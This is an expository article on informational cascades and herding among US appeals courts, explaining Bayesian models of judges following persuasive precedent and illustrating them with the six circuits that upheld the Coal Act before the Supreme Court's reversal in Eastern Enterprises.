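# Informational cascades and herding among judges who follow precedent

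## Courts, precedent and what earlier rulings tell a judge

Herding among judges is the tendency of later courts to rule as earlier courts did. Economists treat it as a case of social learning, in which people form beliefs by watching what others do. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys this field. Its best-known idea is the informational cascade, in which each new judge rules the same way regardless of what their own study of the case suggests, so further rulings add no information and a few early mistakes can become settled law.

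The theory starts from an ordinary situation. A judge on a federal appeals court studies a new statute on employment contracts and concludes that it favours the employee. Two appeals courts in other parts of the country have already ruled that the same words favour the employer. Those rulings don't bind the judge, but the judges who made them read the same text and heard lawyers on both sides before reaching the opposite conclusion.

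*The Votes of Other Judges* (Posner and Vermeule 2016) describes two ways a judge in this position can vote. The judge can consider only the legal sources and the lawyers' arguments, or can also treat colleagues' votes as information, since the colleagues worked from the same material. The paper discusses judges who sit on one court, but judges face much the same choice when the earlier rulings come from other courts. The second approach seems sensible for any judge who admits to making mistakes, but it leaves open how much weight to give two contrary rulings, and whether two should count twice as much as one.

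### Binding and persuasive precedent

How a judge uses an earlier ruling depends first on whether the judge must follow it. *Learning While Setting Precedents* (Chen and Eraslan, 2020) defines two kinds of precedent in US law. A judge must follow a binding precedent wherever it applies, but is free to reject a persuasive precedent or to use whatever information it contains.

Whether a ruling binds a judge or can only persuade depends on which court issued it. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) describes three ranks of federal courts: district courts, which hold trials; 13 courts of appeals; and the Supreme Court. Twelve of the courts of appeals each cover a region called a circuit, and lawyers use the same word for the court itself. The thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, hears patent cases and certain other subjects from the whole country. A First Circuit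 ruling binds the district courts in Maine and Massachusetts but can only persuade those in California, which belongs to the Ninth Circuit.

Appeals courts usually sit in panels of three judges, and the first panel to publish a ruling on a question also generally binds every later panel of that circuit. Only the Supreme Court, Congress or a later panel with the power to overrule, typically a larger bench sitting "en banc", can undo that ruling.

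The Supreme Court rarely reviews appeals court decisions, because it chooses its own cases and takes few. It decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 Term, while the 12 regional courts of appeals published 3,420 precedential opinions in fiscal year 2025. Most federal questions are therefore settled by a court of appeals, and two circuits can answer the same question differently, which lawyers call a circuit split. The Congressional Research Service lists 97 decisions from 2025 in which an appeals court acknowledged a split that was still unresolved in July 2026.

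The judge with the employment statute faces an issue of first impression, a question that the judge's own jurisdiction has never decided, though other circuits may have decided it several times. *The Path of Law* (Taboni, 2025) studies how courts learn from one another and covers only such issues, because only there are courts both free of binding precedent and unsure which outcome they prefer. In a handful of interviews, former appeals-court clerks told Taboni that when no precedent applied, they looked to other circuits' opinions for guidance. The clerks said their judges then did what they thought best, which did not always mean following those opinions.

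Models of cascades and herding apply best where judges are free to depart from earlier rulings. Where precedent binds, the judge's opinion of the earlier ruling doesn't affect the outcome, and the new ruling shows only that the judge obeyed. Thirty rulings from one circuit on one question may therefore rest on the thinking of a single three-judge panel. The line between binding and non-binding precedent is not always sharp. Sandler points out in *Uncompelling Uniformity* that some courts give other circuits' rulings something close to binding force by putting the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to depart from them.

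### Private readings and Bayes' rule

A judge's private reading, called a signal in formal models, is the judge's own conclusion from studying the case. It is right more often than chance, but it can be wrong. Other courts see the judge's ruling but not the private reading.

In the simplest model that Bikhchandani and colleagues present, there are two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and each person's reading is right with the same probability *p*, somewhere above one half. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of each piece of evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

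**odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)**

Suppose that *p* is 0.7 for every court, an arbitrary figure, and take the claim that the statute favours the employer. The odds start at 1. A reading in the employer's favour turns up 70 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 30 per cent of the time if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3. A reading in the employee's favour multiplies them by 3/7. If each of the two other courts simply ruled on its own private reading, the judge should reckon:

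**1 × 3/7 (the judge's reading) × 7/3 (first court) × 7/3 (second court) = 7/3**

Odds of 7 to 3 are a probability of 70 per cent, so a judge who was 70 per cent confident that the employee should win ought to be 70 per cent confident in the employer after looking at the other rulings. One of the two contrary readings cancels the judge's own, which leaves one in favour of the employer. When all the readers are equally accurate, only the difference between the number of readings on each side matters.

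This result depends heavily on the judges being equally accurate. If a judge's readings are right 85 per cent of the time, a reading for the employee carries odds of 17 to 3, or about 5.7 to 1. The two courts' readings together carry odds of about 5.4 to 1 the other way, so the judge should stay with the employee, though only by a small margin.

The sum also assumes that each ruling reveals a private reading, which is not always true. Taboni's example is a police search of a house with a thermal camera. A court excludes the evidence if the search was more intrusive than the court's own line allows, but nobody is sure how intrusive a heat image is. Ω is the most that the true intrusiveness could differ, in either direction, from what the bare facts suggest. Taboni shows that the court's private reading affects its ruling only if the apparent intrusiveness is within Ω(2*p* − 1) of the court's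 line. If *p* is 0.7, that distance is 0.4Ω. Outside that band, the court would rule the same way on either reading, so a later court that knows where the line was learns nothing new from the ruling and should not change its odds.

Courts also differ in how readily they exclude evidence. When a court that seldom excludes evidence does so, a more liberal court has good reason to exclude it too, whereas the same ruling from a court that excludes readily gives a more conservative court less reason to follow. Judges can also differ in legal method. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?*, a response to an early sketch of Posner and Vermeule's idea, suggests that a judge should count other judges' votes only if they share relevant parts of the judge's interpretative framework. That seems slightly too strong, given Taboni's result that a ruling against a court's usual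 leaning can inform a court with different views. But judges should still allow for differences in how others interpret statutes before counting their votes.

### Independent judges and copyists

The calculation multiplied the two courts' contributions, which is valid only if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the second court copied the first and would have done so whatever its own reading. Once the first court had ruled, the second court's ruling was certain whichever answer is right, so it multiplies the odds by 1. The judge is left with one reading on each side and even odds, although the law reports look the same as they would if the courts had decided independently.

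The gap grows with the number of courts. If ten courts agree after ten independent readings, each 70 per cent reliable, their agreement justifies odds of nearly 4,800 to 1 that they are right. If nine of them copied the first, it justifies odds of only 7 to 3. Vermeule (2007) makes the same point about voters in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason*, where he notes that if nine of ten defer completely to a leader, only one vote counts.

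Vermeule criticizes an old argument for respecting precedent. Edmund Burke held that each person's private stock of reason is small and that people do better to draw on the accumulated capital of nations and ages. Modern defenders of this argument usually rely on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right. If voters decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. When each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78 per cent of the time, and in a group of eleven 92 per cent.

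On this view, a line of precedents is a vote taken over time. Vermeule objects that judges who take Burke's advice and follow the line to borrow its wisdom add no judgment of their own, so the line becomes less informative as more judges rely on it. Later judges also face a slightly different question from the first judge, because they must decide how much weight the first answer deserves as well as what the rule should be.

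Copying can still be sensible for the judge who copies. Vermeule concedes that if the leader is a much better judge than the followers, deference may make both the followers and the group more accurate. But followers who copy the leader add no evidence of their own.

Independence in this sense is statistical and does not require isolation. Vermeule insists that deliberation alone does not damage it. A judge who tests a colleague's argument and finds it good has still exercised judgment. Independence suffers when the judge treats the colleague's conclusion as a reason in itself. Keeping conclusions hidden prevents that but does not guarantee independence. Taboni notes that courts get most of their information on new issues from the litigants. If the same lawyers file the same misleading brief in three circuits, all three courts may make the same mistake, even if they know nothing of each other.

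### Three reasons to follow

If the judge rules for the employer, it may be because the earlier rulings, taken as evidence, outweigh the judge's own reading, as in the calculation. A cascade can form when judge after judge reasons this way.

Following precedent also saves work. Chen and Eraslan model a decision-maker who is unsure of the correct ruling until a laborious investigation reveals it. A judge who accepts an earlier court's answer avoids that work and may never form a private reading of the case, whereas a judge persuaded by the evidence in earlier rulings has formed one and set it aside.

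Or the judge may want to agree with the other courts, for the sake of consistent law or for a more personal reason. Sandler quotes a 2019 decision of the Tenth Circuit, *United States v. Thomas*, which holds that a court should not create a split merely because it finds the contrary arguments "marginally better". A judge who accepts that rule can follow the other circuits even while thinking they are probably wrong.

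Why a judge followed an earlier ruling makes no difference to the parties, but it matters a great deal to the next judge, because a ruling made to save effort or keep the peace is weak evidence about the merits. Two circuits can also reach the same result without either following the other. Taboni borrows a comparison from research on how policies spread, in which two cities may both ban smoking in restaurants because the second learned from the first, or because each had its own evidence about second-hand smoke.

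The basic cascade models include only the first reason. They assume that a court gains nothing by agreeing with others, loses nothing by disagreeing, and gets its private reading without effort. These assumptions isolate the effect of information. However, a run of matching rulings is not by itself evidence for the models, because the reasons they leave out could also produce one.

### What a "correct" ruling could be

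The models so far assume that a statute has a right answer, which a judge's private reading can get right or wrong. Lawyers disagree about that assumption. The current U.S. Supreme Court accepts it for statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the majority rejected the *Chevron* doctrine, which had sometimes required courts to defer to a government agency's permissible reading of a statute even when they read it differently. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) identifies the majority's most important premise as the claim that every statute has "a single, best meaning". Judge Richard Posner took a different view of judging. In a passage that the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *How Judge Posner Thinks Judges Should Think* quotes, he asks only that a decision be reasonable in light of the competing interests, and adds that a reasonable decision is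 not necessarily a "right" one.

The models can work with a weaker assumption than the Court's premise. Vermeule says a legal question can have a right answer in three ways: it may be partly factual, it may ask which ruling would best serve an agreed goal, or it may have a right answer in some other sense. Vermeule thinks few people would deny that many cases fit at least one of these descriptions.

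Modellers define a correct ruling in different ways. In *Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum 1999), appeals courts hold private information about how a supreme court would interpret the law, so the correct ruling is the one the supreme court would make. Chen and Eraslan use the rule that would work best, such as the socially optimal length of an employee's non-compete clause. In Taboni's model, each court has its own ideal rule, so a ruling can be correct for one court and incorrect for another.

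If the correct ruling is the one a higher court would make, people can sometimes find out whether a court was right. In *Sachs v. Republic of Austria* (2013), the Ninth Circuit supported its reading of a statute with the decisions of two other circuits. Sandler recounts that the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it two years later, so by this measure the Ninth Circuit majority was wrong even though two other circuits agreed with it. But the Supreme Court's decisions may themselves depend on how the circuits have ruled. Taboni cites research in which the share of circuits on each side of a split correlates with the side the Supreme Court eventually takes. The justices may be reaching the right answer in the same way as the majority of circuits, or they may be giving weight to the majority, and the correlation does not show which. Defining the correct ruling as the rule that would work best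 avoids this circularity, but a court may never learn whether it found that rule.

As Vermeule says, someone who denies that there are right answers in any of these senses has left the informational framework. The two contrary rulings would then be no evidence against the judge's reading of the employment statute, though the judge might still follow them to save time or keep the law uniform.

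## How judges come to set aside their own reading of a case

When two equally accurate courts have ruled for the employer, the judge interpreting the employment statute has good reason to do the same, despite reading it differently. But the next court then sees three rulings for the employer, and the third adds no evidence because that judge would have ruled the same way whatever their own reading of the statute.

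*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a line of people who each have good reason to ignore what they privately know. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently reaches much the same conclusion. Neither paper is about courts, but the first includes a similar case, in which a journal referee who is unsure of judging a paper's quality correctly learns that two other journals have already rejected it.

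### One judge at a time

In this model, as in the earlier calculation, two answers are equally likely and each judge has an independent private reading that is right with probability *p*. The judges now rule one after another in a fixed order, and each sees all the earlier rulings but none of the readings behind them. Each wants only to give the right answer and knows that the others reason the same way.

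The model also needs a rule for ties. For now, the rule is that a judge whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their private reading, and *p* is again 0.7.

The first judge has only a private reading of the statute to rely on and rules accordingly, say for the employer. Everyone who sees the ruling can infer that reading. If the second judge also reads the statute as favoring the employer, the second ruling matches the first. If the second judge reads it as favoring the employee, the two readings cancel out, and the judge rules for the employee. Either way, those who see the second ruling can infer the second judge's reading too.

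If the first two judges disagreed, the third is in the same position as the first. If both ruled for the employer, the third judge knows of two readings for the employer. If the third judge's own reading also favours the employer, the odds in the employer's favour rise to (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, or 93 per cent. If it favours the employee, the odds fall to 7 to 3, or 70 per cent, still in the employer's favour. The third judge therefore rules for the employer either way, which begins a cascade, and nobody can tell from the ruling what the judge's own reading was.

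The fourth judge can work out that the third ruling only copied the first two, and so gives it no weight. That leaves the fourth judge with the first two readings and a private one, just as the third judge had, so the fourth judge also follows the first two rulings. Every later judge does the same. Each judge from the third onward has studied the statute and reasoned soundly, yet sets aside their own reading.

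A judge in this model needs to know only how many more past rulings one side has than the other. If the lead is zero or one, the judge follows their own reading of the case. Once the lead reaches two, every later judge rules for the leading side, whatever their own reading.

A cascade can also start when there are more than two possible readings of a case. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that if the number of possible readings is finite and some mild conditions hold, the probability that a cascade has started approaches certainty as more judges rule. If judges kept ruling on their own readings, the evidence from their rulings would eventually outweigh any single reading, and later judges would stop using their own.

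### How often the settled answer is wrong

The chance that a cascade settles on the wrong answer, *W*, is easiest to find by taking the judges in pairs. Starting level, both members of a pair read the case wrongly with probability (1 − *p*)², and a wrong cascade begins. Both read it correctly with probability *p*², and a correct one begins. They split with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which puts the next pair back at the start, facing the same chance *W*. So:

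***W* = (1 − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *W***

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this rearranges to:

***W* = (1 − *p*)² ÷ [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]**

With *p* at 0.7, the probability that two agreeing readings are wrong is 0.09 ÷ 0.58, or 15.5 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the odds that they are right are 49 to 9, a probability of 84.5 per cent. Later rulings do not change those odds, so an observer should be no more confident after a hundred agreeing rulings than after two.

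Each judge still does better by following, because a judge deciding alone would be right only 70 per cent of the time. But the judges as a group do worse than they would by pooling their readings. If 101 judges each published a private reading and everyone went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. In the cascade, only a handful of the 101 readings are used, and the judges are wrong about one time in six. The chance of a wrong cascade, *W*, falls to 5.9 per cent when the chance that a private reading is right, *p*, is 0.8, and rises to 30.8 per cent when *p* is 0.6.

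The outcome depends on the order of the readings as well as their number. If the first two judges read the statute for the employer and the next ninety-eight for the employee, all one hundred rulings go to the employer. Banerjee gives a similar example with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51 per cent chance that A is the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 have private information that favours B, but the one whose information favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second diner's information cancels the first's, so the second diner falls back on the initial odds and also goes to A. The third diner learns nothing from the second's choice and so does the same, as do all the rest.

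If the second diner had gone to B, the third would have known of a signal for B and gone there too, as would everyone after. By joining the herd instead, the second diner harms the rest of the line, which Banerjee calls a "herd externality". The second diner loses nothing by joining, so has no reason to avoid it.

### What a tied judge does

The figure of 15.5 per cent depends on the assumption that tied judges follow their own reading. In the 1992 model, Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin instead. A second judge with a contrary reading then follows the first judge half the time, so two agreeing rulings may rest on one reading and a coin toss. With *p* at 0.7, the odds that the two rulings are right fall from about 5.4:1 to about 3:1. A third judge with a contrary reading is only 57 per cent confident in the earlier answer, but still follows it because that is more than 50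 per cent.

Cascades start sooner under this rule and are wrong more often. The table compares the two rules with a third, under which a judge facing a tie follows the latest ruling.

| When the evidence is tied, the judge | Chance that the cascade is wrong | No cascade yet after two rulings | No cascade yet after ten rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows the private reading | 15.5% | 42% | 1.3% |
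| tosses a coin | 24.7% | 21% | 0.04% |
| follows the latest ruling | 30% | 0% | 0% |

All figures are for *p* = 0.7. Under the last rule, every judge copies the first, so a hundred courts are exactly as reliable as a lone judge, who is right 70 per cent of the time. Judges who toss a coin do little better, at 75.3 per cent, whereas a judge who could see all the earlier readings would approach 100 per cent. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows that under the coin-toss rule, whatever the value of *p*, people who see only each other's choices get less than half of the improvement that sharing their information would bring.

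Even without exact ties, a very small difference in accuracy between judges can have the same effect as a tie rule. Suppose everyone knows that the first judge is right 71 per cent of the time and the others 70 per cent. A second judge with a contrary reading then has a slight reason to defer to the first, and so does everyone after, so they are all right 71 per cent of the time. If the first judge were instead slightly *less* accurate than the rest, the second judge would rule on their own reading, and later judges would have two readings to learn from. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that everyone from the third person onwards is better off in this second case, so a slightly more accurate first judge can make later rulings less accurate.

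Banerjee's full model is different again, and the tie rules in it are deliberately the ones that make herding least likely. There are infinitely many possible answers and one of them is right. Each person has a reading with probability α, and a reading is correct with probability β. People without a reading copy somebody. If one of them copies a wrong answer before anyone has hit on the right one, the rest of the line follows, and the right answer never comes to light. The chance of that is:

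**(1 − α)(1 − β) ÷ [1 − α(1 − β)]**

If half the people have readings and 70 per cent of readings are correct, the chance that nobody chooses correctly is 17.6 per cent, however long the line is. If nine in ten have readings, it falls to 4.1 per cent. Banerjee also shows that in a large enough population, people would do better on average if the first several had to choose without seeing anyone else's choice. Much the same issue arises in deciding whether panels of judges should vote openly or in secret.

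### Why a long line of rulings can break

If a hundred unanimous rulings came from a cascade, they contain only as much evidence as two judges' own readings, so they are easy to unsettle even though they look firm.

Suppose that after the hundredth ruling for the employer, a historian publishes a study of how the legislature drafted the statute, and every judge reads it. The study favours the employee, and such studies are right 70 per cent of the time, as private readings are. The odds for the employer drop from 49:9 to 7:3. If judge 101's private reading also favours the employee, the odds become even, and the judge follows that reading. Later courts can therefore learn something from judge 101's ruling, as they could not from rulings 3 to 100.

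If the line was wrong, judge 101 has a 70 per cent chance of reading the case correctly, which cancels the lead. The judges who follow then settle on the right answer 84.5 per cent of the time, so one contrary study corrects a wrong line with a probability of 59 per cent. If the line was right and the study misleading, the line is overturned only if judge 101 also misreads the case and the later judges settle on the wrong answer. The chance of both is under 5 per cent, so in this example fragility is mostly a good thing.

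Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that when people toss a coin to settle ties, a public finding can break a cascade even if it is less accurate than a private reading. With *p* at 0.7, it needs to be right only a little more than 57 per cent of the time. They also calculate the effect of occasional public findings that are each as accurate as a private reading. With *p* at 0.75 and a line of 1,000 people, the correct cascade is under way at the end 81 per cent of the time without any public findings, 86 per cent with an average of one, and 98 per cent with an average of ten.

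A well-informed judge can also break a cascade. If the cascade rests on two readings of 70 per cent reliability, the judge's own reading must be right more than 84.5 per cent of the time to outweigh them. The judge in the earlier example who was right 85 per cent of the time could therefore rule against two courts, or against two hundred if all but the first two were only following earlier rulings.

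Even the suspicion that the right answer has changed may be enough to break a cascade. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives an example in which people choose in turn, with a 5 per cent chance that the better choice switches after the hundredth person. Person 101 can no longer rely on the earlier choices and goes back to private information. Later people then settle on the opposite choice a little over 9 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the better choice changes.

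Cascades are fragile in this way, whereas conformity that rests on punishing dissenters tends to get harder to break as more people conform. But a cascade is fragile only if judges understand how the line of rulings came about. A judge who mistakes a hundred rulings for a hundred independent judgments is unlikely to change course because of one historian.

### Readings that vary in strength

So far every reading has been equally strong, but in real cases some readings are stronger than others. One judge finds the statute unclear and leans slightly towards the employee, while another finds a clause that almost settles the case. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) allows for such differences, and in its model the outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how strong a reading can be.

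Readings are *bounded* if no private reading can justify confidence above some fixed level. Suppose that no reading is stronger than 20 to 1. Once the earlier rulings favour one answer by more than 20 to 1, no judge's reading can outweigh them, so judges stop adding evidence and the answer stays the same, right or wrong. A high limit makes wrong answers rare. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, calculate that if a judge can sometimes get a reading that alone justifies 95 per cent confidence, a line of rational judges settles on the wrong answer no more than about 5 per cent of the time. This holds however rare such readings are, as long as they are possible.

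When readings are *unbounded*, their strength has no limit, so a judge may still have one strong enough to go against the earlier rulings, however lopsided they are. Smith and Sørensen proved that rulings then eventually settle on the right answer. Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose the odds implied by the rulings settled at, say, 50 to 1 for the wrong answer. Every new judge would still have some fixed chance of dissenting, and that chance would be higher than if the favored answer were right. Anyone watching long enough could tell from the number of dissents whether it was right, so the odds could not have settled there. Later judges also learn a good deal from a dissent that breaks a long line of rulings, because only a very strong reading could have produced it.

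The same work distinguishes a herd from a cascade, which always occur together in the simple model. A herd forms when all judges from some point on rule the same way. It is a cascade only if they would have done so whatever their private readings. With unbounded readings there are herds but no cascades, because any judge in the herd could have had a reading strong enough to dissent, though none did. Bounded readings can also produce a "limit cascade", in which each judge still has some chance of dissenting, but the chance shrinks so fast that from some point on nobody does, and the line of cases may stay wrong forever. A court record shows only how the judges ruled, so it can reveal a long run of agreement but not whether the run is a cascade.

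When readings are unbounded, judges eventually reach the right answer, but Kavaler (2019), in *On uniform boundedness of sequential social learning*, notes that recent papers find this learning is typically very slow. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, show that the logarithm of the odds on the right answer would grow in proportion to the number of judges if they could see each other's readings, but grows more slowly when they see only rulings. As a line of agreeing rulings gets longer, a judge needs a stronger contrary reading to depart from it, so later judges learn less from each new ruling that follows it.

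When readings follow a bell curve, the logarithm of the odds grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rulings. Going from 100 rulings to 10,000 multiplies it by only about 1.4, whereas it would grow by a factor of 100 if judges could see each other's readings. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also find that the average time until the last mistake can be infinite if very strong readings are rare enough, even though the mistakes are certain to stop eventually.

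The distinction between the two kinds of model matters less for courts than it may seem. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could show whether overwhelming readings are extremely rare or don't exist, and they treat the choice between the models as largely a matter of convenience. An appellate question may come before a dozen circuits, so a guarantee that holds only after millions of rulings doesn't help the next court that has to decide it.

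Smith and Sørensen found another possible outcome when people want different things. Suppose some judges lean towards employers and others towards employees, and later courts cannot tell which kind of judge made each ruling. The rulings may reach a point where their mix would be the same whichever answer is right. Judges of each kind then keep splitting between the two answers, and nobody can learn anything more from the record. Lasting disagreement between courts therefore doesn't prove that they are still learning.

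### Followers who count every ruling

All of these results assume that judges are sophisticated enough to discount rulings that merely followed others. Eyster and Rabin consider "naive" followers, who understand that people act on private information but forget that those people also watched the people before them. When 100 diners in a row have gone to restaurant A, a rational observer counts two signals in its favour, while a naive one counts 100.

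In the simple model with *p* at 0.7, naive judges give the same rulings as rational ones, and so are wrong equally often. Until a cascade starts, every ruling reveals a reading, so counting each one is correct. Afterwards, both kinds of judge follow the earlier rulings, but naive judges keep counting each ruling as a new reading and become far more confident. After ten unanimous rulings, a rational observer puts the odds that they are correct at 5.4 to 1, and a naive one at nearly 4,800 to 1. So a cascade among naive judges is not fragile. One contrary study is enough to make a rational judge return to the private reading, whereas a naive judge would need nine after ten rulings and 99 after a hundred.

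Naive followers also go wrong in richer settings where rational ones would not. Eyster and Rabin let each person announce an exact probability instead of a yes or no, and let readings be of any strength. Rational people then always reach the truth. Among naive people, the third person counts the first person's reading twice, once directly and once through the second person's announcement. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. If the first few readings are misleading, this doubling can make them outweigh everything that comes later.

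In the main simulation, about 11 per cent of naive lines ended up practically certain of the wrong answer. By the tenth person, 11.2 per cent were at least 95 per cent confident in it, against 0.2 per cent of rational lines. Eyster and Rabin also prove that confident error has to be rare among rational people in any such model. Where two answers start out equally likely, the chance of being 99 per cent sure of the wrong one is at most 1 in 99. So if courts are often both certain and wrong, the rational model can't explain it. (Their proof that naive followers always end up certain of one answer or the other had a gap, which Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, closed without changing the result.)

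Naive followers can be worse off for having seen what others did. Suppose the penalty for an announced probability is the fourth power of its distance from the truth. Someone who knows nothing and always announces 50 per cent loses 1/16. Naive followers who are always certain but wrong one time in nine lose 1/9 on average. Watching others never makes rational people worse off on average. Eyster and Rabin present complete naivety as an extreme case, and it takes laboratory experiments to find out how close real people come to it.

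Double counting is harder to avoid when courts do not rule one at a time. Suppose that one circuit rules first, two more rule at about the same time after seeing only the first, and a fourth sees all three. For simplicity, assume that each court publishes its odds and that the first three all read the statute for the employer. The first court announces odds of 7 to 3 for the employer. The second and third each combine those odds with their own reading and announce 49 to 9. If the fourth court multiplied all three figures, it would get about 69 to 1, but the three readings justify only about 12.7 to 1. To get the right figure, it has to multiply the second and third courts' odds and then divide by the first court's, since both already include it.

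So if the second and third courts' announcements stay the same, the fourth court should be less confident in the employer the more confident the first court was. Eyster and Rabin call this "anti-imitation". In a later paper, *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful*, they prove that rational people must anti-imitate in most natural arrangements other than a single line, and that in any arrangement a rational person imitates, on balance, at most one of the others.

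## Appeals courts that follow one another, and what written opinions change

The models so far apply to any people who decide one after another, whether they are choosing restaurants or deciding cases. Daughety and Reinganum built their model for appeals courts. Its judges also decide one after another, but they have the more specific task of working out what a higher court would decide.

### Guessing a higher court's answer

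In this model, several appeals courts of equal rank decide a set of related cases. There are two possible answers, and the one a supreme court would give is correct for every case. The courts rule one at a time, in an order they do not choose. Each has some private information about the correct answer, sees what the earlier courts decided, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Earlier decisions do not bind them, so Daughety and Reinganum call the effect of those decisions "persuasive influence".

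As decisions accumulate, later courts rely more on them and less on their private information. If the strength of that private information is limited, a cascade results, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that it is often wrong. Even without such a limit, extensive imitation is very likely when there are many courts, and most of their private information never enters the record.

This can happen quickly even without a limit, as an example shows. Suppose that each court's reading of the employment statute is a number drawn from a bell curve, centred a little above zero if the employer should win and equally far below zero if the employee should. The further a reading is from zero, the stronger it is. A court that relied only on its own reading would be right 70 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens if the first six courts all rule for the employer.

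| Rulings for the employer so far | Odds that they are right | Odds if each court had ignored the others | Chance that the next court joins them if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 3.5 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 4.4 to 1 | 12.7 to 1 | 82% |
| 4 | 5.3 to 1 | 30 to 1 | 86% |
| 5 | 6.1 to 1 | 69 to 1 | 88% |
| 6 | 6.8 to 1 | 161 to 1 | 90% |

The second court would join the line 91 per cent of the time if the line were right and 61 per cent of the time if it were wrong, so its agreement multiplies the odds that the line is right by about 1.5. For the sixth court the chances are 99 and 88 per cent, and its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.1. A seventh court would rule for the employee only if its own reading favoured the employee by more than 6.8 to 1. If the first six were wrong, it would get a reading that strong about one time in ten.

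According to Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, Daughety and Reinganum predict inefficient herding, in which judges follow earlier decisions too much because they want to decide correctly. This herding harms later courts, as in Banerjee's herd externality.

### Six circuits and the Coal Act

Daughety and Reinganum illustrate the model with a then-recent decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a basic provision of a law that six circuits had upheld. Their abstract doesn't name the case, but the description fits *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), decided the year before they published.

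The law was the Coal Industry Retiree Health Benefit Act of 1992, or Coal Act. Congress passed it to rescue the health plans of retired miners, which were running out of money. The Act made companies that had signed past wage agreements with the miners' union pay for retirees' care, even if they had since left the industry. Eastern Enterprises mined coal until 1965. It had signed the union's 1950 agreement and some later ones, but not the 1974 agreement, the first to expressly guarantee lifetime health benefits. The Social Security Administration nevertheless made Eastern responsible for Samuel East, a retired miner who had worked for the company from 1946 to 1960, and for his wife. Eastern sued, arguing among other things that the Act denied it due process and took its property without compensation.

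*Eastern Enterprises v. Chater* reached the First Circuit after five other circuits had rejected constitutional challenges to the Act, the Second in 1995 and the Seventh, Sixth, Third and Fourth in 1996. Writing for the court, Judge Selya (1997) called Eastern's constitutional arguments "retreads which have taken their lumps" in those circuits. He acknowledged that the five decisions did not bind the First Circuit but found them "convincing", and the court ruled against Eastern, becoming the sixth circuit to reject such a challenge.

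On June 25, 1998, the Supreme Court reversed the First Circuit in *Eastern* by five votes to four. Chief Judge Becker later wrote in *Unity Real Estate Co. v. Hudson* that the decision held unconstitutional the part of the Act that made former mine operators pay for retired miners' health benefits. Its practical reach was narrower than this description may suggest. In a later Third Circuit opinion, Judge McKee upheld the assignment of about 70 retired miners to other companies that had relied on *Eastern*.

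Six circuits in a row were therefore wrong by the model's definition of a correct ruling. The case shows that unanimity among appeals courts does not guarantee that the Supreme Court will agree. It is much weaker evidence of a cascade, because nobody knows how the First Circuit would have ruled if the other five had struck the Act down, or if it had gone first.

There is also good reason to think the court might have upheld the Act anyway. Selya's opinion spends many paragraphs on the merits, and most of the authorities on the due process claim are Supreme Court decisions, which required judges to uphold an economic law if it had any conceivable rational basis. Selya noted that the Supreme Court had not struck down a purely economic law on substantive due process grounds in more than 60 years. Any circuit that worked through those cases alone would probably have reached the same result. The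 six courts would then have made the same mistake because they all relied on the same misleading precedents.

Selya did draw on the other circuits' opinions, citing them on particular points such as whether the Act was retroactive and whether Congress could reasonably find that the early wage agreements had implied a promise of lifetime care. But a judge could cite five circuits after weighing their arguments or after merely counting how many took each side.

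The Supreme Court's vote was close, so the circuits may have read its earlier cases well and been unlucky. Four justices would have upheld the Act as applied to Eastern, and one of the dissents relied, as Selya had, on the presumption that acts of Congress are constitutional. If one justice in the majority had voted the other way, all six circuits would have been right. The majority also did not agree on a reason. Four of its members relied on the Takings Clause, which restricts the taking of private property, and Justice Kennedy supplied the fifth vote without joining their opinion. *Nontraditional Takings and the Coal Act* (1999) notes that the lower courts in Eastern's case had relied more heavily on due process. A line of agreeing opinions may have drawn attention to due process at the expense of the takings argument, though Eastern had raised both.

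Finally, Daughety and Reinganum could use the case only because the Supreme Court took it and reversed. One reversal can't show how often six circuits agree and are right, or how often they agree on a mistake that no one discovers.

### Why agreement protects a mistake

Cascades are fragile in theory, but Daughety and Reinganum expect wrong ones among courts to last because the public news that could break them seldom arrives. In the US, they argue, that news would be a Supreme Court decision on a question that the lower courts have all answered the same way. The Court must wait for a losing party to appeal, and it rarely reviews decisions when the lower courts agree.

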